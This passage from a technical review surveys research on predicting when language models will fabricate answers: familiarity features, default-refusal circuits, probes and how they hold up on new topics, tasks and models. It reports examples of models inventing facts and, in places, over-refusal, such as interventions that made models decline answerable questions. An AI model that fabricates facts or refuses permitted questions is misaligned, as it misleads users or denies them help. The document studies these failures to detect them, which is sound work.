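A single graded answer is a harder baseline for the probes to beat. Guessing an expected accuracy of 1 if the model's one answer was right and 0 if it was wrong gives a loss equal to the average of μ × (1 − μ). On the competition problems in MATH-500, this loss was 0.024 to 0.054, and the probes did about as well, at 0.022 to 0.047. On TriviaQA, it works out to between 0.05 and 0.07, clearly better than the probes' 0.10 to 0.12. The low TriviaQA figure also means that these models get most trivia questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so labels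 from a single answer are less misleading there than in the bridge example.

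## Why the model's state carries a warning

A probe can predict errors even if no one knows what it is detecting. It might detect that the coming answer is false, or only that the name in the question is unfamiliar. The difference matters when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact the user wants. To find out which, researchers have looked for features inside models that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names, and altered those features to see how the answers change.

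### Features for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original activation as accurately as possible while using few non-zero entries. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has a fixed vector, its direction. The reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features:

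x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation, each a is a feature's strength, each d is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Because few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise in the text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that respond to familiarity in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they then measured how often it was active at the last token of the name:

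separation score = share of unknown names where it is active − share of known names where it is active

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find a general feature, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the smaller model. The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the known-name feature responds to the correct versions.

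Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by adding each feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used the chat version of the smaller model and 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

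Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model fabricate. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the feature was strengthened. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In later layers, some attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the heads attended less to names, even known ones.

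A separate test compared the model's features on right and wrong answers, leaving out questions the model declined. This is closer to predicting fabrication. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 before the answer began. In ordinary text, that feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

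### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. They traced how the model's internal features strengthen or suppress one another before it produces the first word of its reply.

In one case, the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, such as his, strengthen this tendency. The word "sport" activates other features that make the model more likely to name one, but they are too weak to override the default, and the model responds with an apology that it has no record of him.

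If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers could also undo the default by strengthening the known-answer features for the Batkin question, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

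The circuit can misfire when the name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened those active features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

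This account comes from a handful of prompts, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, whereas in Gemma the unknown-name feature could make the model decline to discuss a famous player. The researchers therefore probably found only part of the mechanism.

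If the account is roughly right, a familiarity signal will be most accurate on questions about unfamiliar names, where a warning is least useful because the model usually declines to answer anyway. Suppose a model lacks the answers to 100 questions, 60 about unfamiliar names and 40 about familiar ones. If it still answers 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, it will fabricate 6 answers about unfamiliar names and 32 about familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar names would flag 60 questions, none of which the model can answer, but would catch only 6 of the 38 fabrications.

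Not every model has such a reliable default. Gemma 3 12B, for example, usually gave information about Jung and Gonen's invented names. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that the outcome depends partly on which fact the user asks for. Some relations are close to linear, meaning that roughly the same simple formula converts the activation for any subject into the activation for its attribute. A model can apply such a formula to an invented subject and get a plausible value, so it may not detect that it has no information about the subject. For less linear relations, it would need information about that particular subject, and the absence of that information should be easier to detect. If this is correct, a predictor should use the relation as well as the name, both of which appear in the question.

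### Familiar names and missing facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness in the same four Polish models, which have 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study asked them "Who is …?" about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. It also included cities, writers and musicians, but checked the answers only for athletes.

Besides an ordinary linear probe, Brzezinka tested two measures of how concentrated a layer's activity is. One of them, the inverse participation ratio, squares each neuron's activation, divides it by the total to get a share p, and adds up the squared shares:

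inverse participation ratio = Σ p²

For four neurons with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares of the total squared activation are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, and the squares of these shares sum to 0.58. If all four activations were equal, the sum would be 0.25. Calculating this sum requires no fitted weights, although someone still has to choose a layer.

At the last token of the prompt, the better of the two concentration measures separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. The probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Famous athletes were just as easy to separate from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

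Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. Brzezinka compared each model's right and wrong answers at several levels of strictness, and eight of these comparisons had enough of both. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. In three of the eight, it was lower than the score the same procedure reached on randomly shuffled labels. With only 42 athletes, even the 0.93 is weak evidence of a real signal.

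Familiarity was almost perfectly readable even in the smallest model, but accuracy depended heavily on model size. Under the more lenient grading, the smallest model got all five sampled answers right for 6 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements.

These models also show that a familiarity signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. They declined twice and hedged once in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people. A familiarity probe would be very useful for models like these, because they answer almost every question about unfamiliar people.

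Part of the difficulty comes from labelling whole entities as known or unknown, because a model may correctly give an athlete's team but not his birthplace. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) instead labels each pair of an entity and a relation, which better fits a predictor's task of judging a specific query. For Gemma 2 2B, this gave 7,380 known facts and 7,268 "forgotten" ones.

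### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is false, but it draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which the model would also use to answer correctly that he studied there. If the model says that an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association and is guessing.

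To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts in Wikidata. They stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

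The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer (available only afterwards) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

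Page views predict associated errors no better than guessing, and the probes do only somewhat better. Like KEEN, the probe on the name can't use the words that follow the name, so it assigns the same risk to "Barack Obama was born in" and "Barack Obama studied in". A probe on the last token can use the whole sentence, but this helped little in these tests.

A single AUROC for all errors can hide this weakness. Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors. If one probe achieved both scores for the subject's name, 0.65 on associated errors and 0.91 on the others, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.65 + 0.84 × 0.91 ≈ 0.87. That looks good, although the probe misses many associated errors.

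The way Cheang and colleagues define the two kinds of error may somewhat exaggerate the contrast in the table. Unassociated errors are by definition those in which the subject's name had little influence, so a probe that detects this influence will find them easily. However, directly changing the activations at the name, an intervention not used for labelling, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

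Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. In the group with the fewest page views, 94% of all responses were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the group with the most page views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Unassociated errors still outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one in that group, so a model can fail to recall anything useful even about a famous person.

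Cheang and colleagues also tried training Llama to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly, so it barely distinguished false associations from true ones. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

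The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives a similar example. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and altering its entity-recognition features affected this error too.

### Errors despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each question six times, once taking the most likely answer and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They assumed the model knew the answer if all six responses were right and didn't know it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the questions had both right and wrong responses.

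The researchers then put the known questions into other prompts, such as ones that told the model to be truthful, imitated a hesitant user or resembled a typical assistant's instructions. The models now got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

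The six-answer test can overestimate what a model knows. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would still pass about half the time, so the models probably got some of the "known" questions wrong occasionally. To check the categories, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations toward those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

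For these models, not knowing the answer is still the main problem. When instructed to be truthful, Llama made errors on about 3.5% of all TriviaQA questions despite knowing the answer, and it didn't know the answer to another 31%. Errors despite knowledge were about a tenth of the two combined, and about a twentieth on Natural Questions.

The share may be larger in models that know more. In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of scientists, GPT-5.2 had the relevant facts in about half of the cases it got wrong. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices that require no obscure knowledge, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right choice is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking tempting. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These are reasoning errors,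 not fabrications, but they show that a model can fail on a question in which everything is familiar.

Entity frequency can't predict errors of this kind, because it is the same however the user words the question. An assessor would have to see the full prompt, including any instructions, and be trained on the particular model's results. Simhi and colleagues compared two models' errors on questions that both had the knowledge to answer. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, only 9% to 16% were wrong for both. Even within one model, two styles of prompt shared only 29% to 47% of their errors.

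A probe on the prompt's last token has a better chance, because the activations there reflect the prompt's wording and any instructions. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to detect errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, and the probes worked about as well on new prompt styles as on the one used in training. But these probes used activations from the end of the answer, so they don't show that the errors are predictable from the question. A model's confidence is not a reliable guide either, because models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

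### When the tendency to abstain comes too late

A later study suggests a somewhat different account of why models answer when they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied unanswerable questions in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model generates anything, they compare its scores for possible first tokens:

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

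If the scores are 14.0 and 12.5, the margin is 1.5 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin's AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions averaged 0.81, but the margin predicted an answer for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then calculated how much each part of the model contributed to the margin. Whether the model eventually answered or abstained, the contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers. Only the later layers pushed strongly toward abstaining, and often not enough to reverse the result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining seemed to be the default, and recognising a name suppressed it. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and the Haiku examples were about unfamiliar people rather than unanswerable questions.

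To find which parts matter, the researchers gave each part an adjustable switch and looked for switches that kept their setting under pressure to change it. This picked out a median of 5% of the parts. The researchers classified some of these as promoting answers and others as promoting abstention. When they amplified the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold, models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but declined 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%.

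The classification is not entirely convincing. Removing the parts that supposedly promote answers mostly made models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. These parts therefore seem to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones rather than simply push it to answer.

A small classifier trained on the contributions of all these parts made the right decision about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin's sign. It also declined fewer answerable questions, 13% instead of 32%. Its average AUROC was 0.86, only slightly above the 0.84 for a detector trained on the models' full activations, so identifying the specific parts adds little to prediction. The researchers found similar sets of parts in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 35B, where the classifier also improved on the margin.

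The margin could also help with ordinary factual questions. Most probes estimate whether a model lacks the answer, while the margin indicates whether it is about to answer anyway, and a fabrication requires both. A system that combined them could flag only the questions where the model probably lacks the answer but is about to give one. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, so how well this combination would work is unknown. It would still miss the Karpathy error if the model's familiarity with his name made the probe indicate that the model knew his papers.

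## How the flags hold up on new topics, tasks and models

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from a favourable test, in which the new questions come from the same collection as the ones used to fit the predictor. A company that deploys a predictor can't count on such a close match. It may fit a probe to trivia, which is easy to grade, when its users mostly ask about contracts and medicines. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift.

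The topic may change while the questions stay short and factual, or the format may change from open questions to multiple choice. A change of task, such as from answering questions to summarising articles, is a larger shift. The company may also switch to another model. Over time, the users' questions, the facts and the model can all change together.

### New topics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested what happens when the topic changes. They asked six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, about 60,000 TriviaQA questions and fitted a difference-of-means probe to each model's activations at the last token of the question. They then applied each probe, without refitting it, to five other sets of questions. Three cover narrow kinds of fact: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won a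 given Olympic event. The other two are simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and the school maths problems in GSM8K.

They compared the probe with two methods that don't use activations. One is an assessor trained on the same trivia results using embeddings of the questions. The other is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and the average over all six models.

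| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Assessor | Stated confidence | Six models: probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
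| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor beats the probe on trivia in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The probe is the best of the three methods on cities and birth years in all six models, and on medals in five of them.

A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, beats the probe on trivia in all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. But on cities, birth years and medals it does worse than the simpler assessor every time. The predictor with the best trivia score is therefore the one that transfers worst to these facts. It has probably learned which trivia topics each model is weak on, which doesn't help much with questions about where cities are.

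All three methods do poorly on GSM8K, and the trivia-only version of P(IK) was also weak there. The difficulty seems to lie in problems that take several steps. Arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the trivia probe scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on simple sums, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions in the activations. The way the models answered may also matter. They solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than such models usually solve when they write out their working, so the probe had to predict the outcome of something like mental arithmetic.

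The probe predicts wrong answers, some of which are not fabrications. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The probe gave these questions higher risk scores than questions to which the model gave a false answer, so part of its AUROC comes from cases where nobody needed a warning. But one of the birth-year questions it rated safest for Mistral 7B was about the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The model answered 1892, which looks like another case of the familiar-name problem.

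Entity frequency hasn't had an equally direct test. Counting mentions needs no fitting, so the resulting ranking can't overfit to one set of questions, but a cutoff can. For instance, Liu and colleagues' best cutoffs for OLMo varied enormously between languages. Frequency also can't be used on most maths problems, which have no entity to count.

### New question formats

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *DRIFT*. Their detector, which an earlier version of the paper called HALT, is a small neural network that reads the activations of all the question's tokens at one layer. They trained it on three sets of open factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions) and on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o graded the answers.

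A detector that uses only the question had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that practitioners can use one detector on varied questions without retraining it.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The transfer test covers one model. Three of the four datasets contain short questions about well-known facts, and only MMLU-Pro changes the format, so most of the dataset pairs involve little more than a change of topic. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that their detector can't find errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning, and they didn't test it on summaries, code or conversations.

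In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared more formats, training probes on 19 signals from inside the model using seven datasets of open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These probes had more information than a pre-generation predictor because they also read the generated answer. They still scored clearly lower on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, and the gap was widest when the format changed.

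Raw activations were among the best signals on familiar data but lost much of their lead on unfamiliar data. Some simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their accuracy. Srey and colleagues think that raw activations contain task-specific details that a probe can learn to rely on.

### New tasks

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They built a test suite, ProbeDrift, and trained over 2,000 probes on 1,800 examples each. The tasks are question answering, with short or long answers, and summarising news articles. For each test set, they trained probes on the same dataset and on four other choices of data.

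The table gives the PRR (0 is chance) of the simple probe that held up best, a small neural network whose input is the middle-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. The last row gives the PRR for the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, a measure that needs no training.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
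|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, various tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, the Llama probe's PRR falls from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.46 when it is trained on different data. For long answers, it falls close to zero. The size of the drop depends on more than how similar the tasks are. A probe trained on several summarisation datasets did better on short questions than one trained on a single other question set, so varied training data may help more than closely related data.

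These probes use the answer, so they can't flag a fabrication before the model generates it. The most robust method in this comparison, the answer's probability, also requires the answer. It beat every trained probe on short answers after nearly every shift.

Stacey and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the probe used only the last token of the prompt, as a pre-generation predictor would. Averaged over both models and three datasets, its PRR was 0.46 when trained on the same dataset, 0.25 when trained on several others and 0.07 when trained on a different task. The probe that averaged over the answer scored 0.58, 0.29 and 0.25. The prompt-only probe is therefore not much worse on a nearby dataset, but it loses almost all its value on a new task.

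Even these figures may be slightly too high, because they come from a single random starting point for each probe. With five starting points for Llama, the answer-reading probe's average PRR on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that probes on the activations of generated code could reach an AUROC of 0.90 on a set of programming problems. The probes transferred partly to other coding tasks but became less accurate on realistic software projects.

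### Why one study finds robustness and another doesn't

Bhatnagar and colleagues found strong transfer and Stacey and colleagues found mostly weak transfer, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

One reason is the scale. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for PRR, so an AUROC looks higher than a PRR for an equally good predictor. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 makes the two roughly comparable:

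rescaled score = 2 × AUROC − 1

Converted to the PRR scale, an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88 becomes 0.44 to 0.76. The nearest equivalent in ProbeDrift, training on several other datasets, gave a PRR of 0.46 for Llama's short answers. The conversion is only approximate. For the ten questions in the first section, predictor A's AUROC of 0.83 converts to 0.67, but its actual PRR was 0.74.

The studies also tested shifts of very different sizes. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested only questions with short or multiple-choice answers, while the worst results in ProbeDrift involve summaries and other long answers. Each study therefore provides little evidence about the cases in the other. The table for trivia, cities and GSM8K shows both patterns in one experiment, where the same probe does well on cities but fails on problems that need several steps.

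Grading explains part of the rest. Stacey and colleagues mostly graded answers with AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether a text is consistent with a reference. When a language model judged the answers, the Llama probe's PRR on short answers was 0.68 on the same dataset and 0.31 to 0.55 after a shift. On long answers after a shift, it was 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 under AlignScore. The best grading method for long answers is uncertain. Probes trained on one grader's verdicts about long answers did no better than chance when tested against the other's.

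How well a probe transfers can also depend on the layer it uses. In ProbeDrift, moving the Llama probe from the middle layer to the last one lowered its PRR on short answers from 0.63 to 0.54 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was trained on a different task, the same change lowered its PRR from 0.35 to −0.14, which is worse than chance. Bhatnagar and colleagues used layer 19 of 28 for all their transfer tests. They had already found that layers around 20 gave the best results for that model on one of the same datasets.

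As with the answerability probes, a layer that works for one kind of question can fail on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B was best on trivia. At that layer, the trivia-trained method scored 0.84 on simple sums, but it would have scored 0.98 at layer 32. On GSM8K it scored 0.50, but would have scored 0.63 at a different layer.

The two broad comparisons of probe designs disagree about linear probes. Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, while Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust. The training method may explain the disagreement. In ProbeDrift, a linear probe trained in small steps had a PRR of 0.26 on a different task, compared with 0.25 for the neural network and 0.05 for a linear probe fitted exactly in a single calculation. Fitting thousands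 of weights exactly to 1,800 examples can easily capture noise.

### How a probe's direction can stop working

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on each new dataset could separate better answers from worse ones, but the direction that distinguishes right from wrong cases had changed.

The small example from the section on probes shows what this means. The probe there had weights of (3, −1) and a midpoint of (2.5, 2.5), and a positive score meant a wrong answer. Suppose that in a new dataset the questions the model gets wrong have average activations of (3, 5), and those it gets right average (2, 2). The two groups are clearly apart, but the probe's scores are:

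wrong: 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × 2.5 = −1

right: 3 × (−0.5) + (−1) × (−0.5) = −1

The probe gives both averages the same score and predicts a right answer for both. A new probe could separate them easily.

The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how much of the separation remains along the old one. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular, as in the example. If it is 0.12, the distance between the averages along the old direction is only 12% of the full distance between them.

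In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answers already labelled right or wrong. Within a dataset, a linear probe could tell the two apart with an average AUROC of 0.95, but the directions for different datasets had a cosine of about 0.12. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the directions are not entirely unrelated. They think that different types of hallucination correspond to different directions.

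The direction also changes when the model writes the answers itself. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on supplied answers. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction from the supplied answers to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.48, about chance. The directions for the two kinds of answers were almost perpendicular. A detector that works on a benchmark's supplied answers may therefore fail completely on the answers a model writes for real users.

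If the information is still there, the simplest remedy is to refit the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful scores from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. Srey and colleagues found that probes became useful with 128 to 256 graded examples. A company could probably grade a few hundred of its users' questions faster than it could develop a probe that works everywhere. But more data of the wrong kind don't help. Scores on GSM8K never rose much above chance, however many trivia questions were used for training.

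A system could also detect when a question is unlike the training data. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each test case lay from the training examples, allowing for how much those examples vary in each direction. For the nearest cases, they weighted the probe's score and the answer's probability equally. They gave the probability more weight as the distance grew, and ignored the probe beyond the midpoint of the training distances. For Llama's short answers, the PRR was 0.66 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and at least 0.57 when the test data shifted. A pre-generation predictor can't use the answer's probability, but it could use the distance to mark its score as unreliable, though they didn't test this.

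### New models

A probe for one model generally can't be used on another. The two models' activations may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the numbers in the same position usually represent different things. If a probe for a Llama model gives a large weight to the 1,742nd number, that is no reason to give the same weight to the 1,742nd number in a Qwen model.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third. They used eight models and seven benchmarks of factual questions, maths, code and tool use. For the Llama and Qwen models, the four ordinary detectors had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. Methods that need no training, such as measuring agreement among sampled answers, did better because they aren't fitted to a particular model.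 The best of these averaged 0.71 to 0.74.

CHORD, their own method, uses relationships between activations instead of the activations themselves, because these relationships may be similar in two models even if the individual numbers are not. It divides the activations into blocks and compares blocks from different tokens and layers, for instance by measuring how far apart they are. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the training models as new and favours changes that also help on that model.

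CHORD averaged 0.79 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models. On the three Llama models, leaving out either the comparison of blocks or the special training lowered the averages to between 0.69 and 0.76.

Deng and colleagues also used labels that capture fabrication more closely than most, because they counted "I don't know" as truthful and only a specific wrong answer as a hallucination. However, CHORD uses both the question and the answer, and the benchmarks were the same for all the models, so these results don't show that a warning from the question alone would transfer to a new model, or that any detector would work on a new model and a new task together.

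FacLens, a predictor by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), is closer to what this would require. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, it is broadly similar to their probe but uses more flexible classifiers and transfers signals between models.

A simpler option is to predict one model's failures from another model's activations. Ji and colleagues did this for Llama 2 using Mistral's activations, with little loss of accuracy. A company could therefore keep one open model for reading questions and fit a new probe on its activations whenever it changes the answering model. It would still have to grade the new model's answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues' reference questions would reduce the grading needed for an assessor.

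### Later dates

Companies update their models often, but none of these studies tests a fixed predictor on successive versions of one model. The closest evidence comes from changes that researchers made themselves. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on new paragraphs, its accuracy on other entities halved, while KEEN's scores for those entities hardly changed.

Probes can still work well after a model update if someone refits them. Lee and colleagues fitted separate linear probes to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version trained to follow instructions, and the probes scored 0.951 and 0.959 respectively. These scores don't show whether an old probe would still work without refitting.

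Fabrication depends on what a model knows and how often it declines to answer, and an update can change one without the other. A new version might know the same facts but, like Claude Mythos 5.1, decline less often. A predictor of ignorance could then rank questions as well as before, while a larger share of the questions it flags lead to fabrication.

Facts also change, and neither a question's wording nor an unchanged model's activations will show that the answer is now out of date.

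### Risk scores after a shift

A probe may still rank the new questions well even if its scores have all shifted up or down together. The shift doesn't affect AUROC or PRR, but it makes a cutoff chosen on the old questions too low or too high.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used their probes as yes-or-no classifiers, with a cutoff chosen on the training questions. The accuracies below seem to weight right and wrong answers equally, so flagging everything or nothing would score 0.50.

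| Model and test questions | AUROC of trivia probe | Accuracy with trivia probe and cutoff | Accuracy after refitting on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, cities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, cities | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ministral 8B, cities | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple sums | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

For Ministral, the probe scores a city question with a wrong answer higher than one with a right answer 84% of the time (an AUROC of 0.84). But it is useless as a classifier, because nearly all the scores fall on the same side of the cutoff. The AUROC doesn't show this problem. The probes for Llama and DeepSeek have the same AUROC on cities, but the Llama cutoff still works and the DeepSeek one mostly doesn't.

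Few studies measure calibration after a shift. Srey and colleagues report calibration for familiar datasets, and ProbeDrift measures only ranking. The trivia-only P(IK) and the answerability probes, both described earlier, tended to lose calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question.

One kind of miscalibration is easy to correct. Suppose the new questions are simply harder or easier overall, while the scores of right and wrong answers are otherwise distributed as before. Then each risk score needs the same adjustment to its odds:

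new odds = old odds × (new failure rate / new success rate) / (old failure rate / old success rate)

For example, a company fits a predictor to questions that its model gets wrong 40% of the time, and an update lowers that rate to 20%. The factor is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.4 / 0.6) = 0.375. A question with a risk of 0.50 has odds of 1, so its new odds are 0.375 and its new risk is 0.27. The company needs only enough graded answers to estimate the new failure rate. But if the scores of right and wrong answers have also changed, as they appear to have done for Ministral, this formula isn't enough, and the company has to recalibrate on graded answers to the new questions.

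### Shortcuts that inflate the scores

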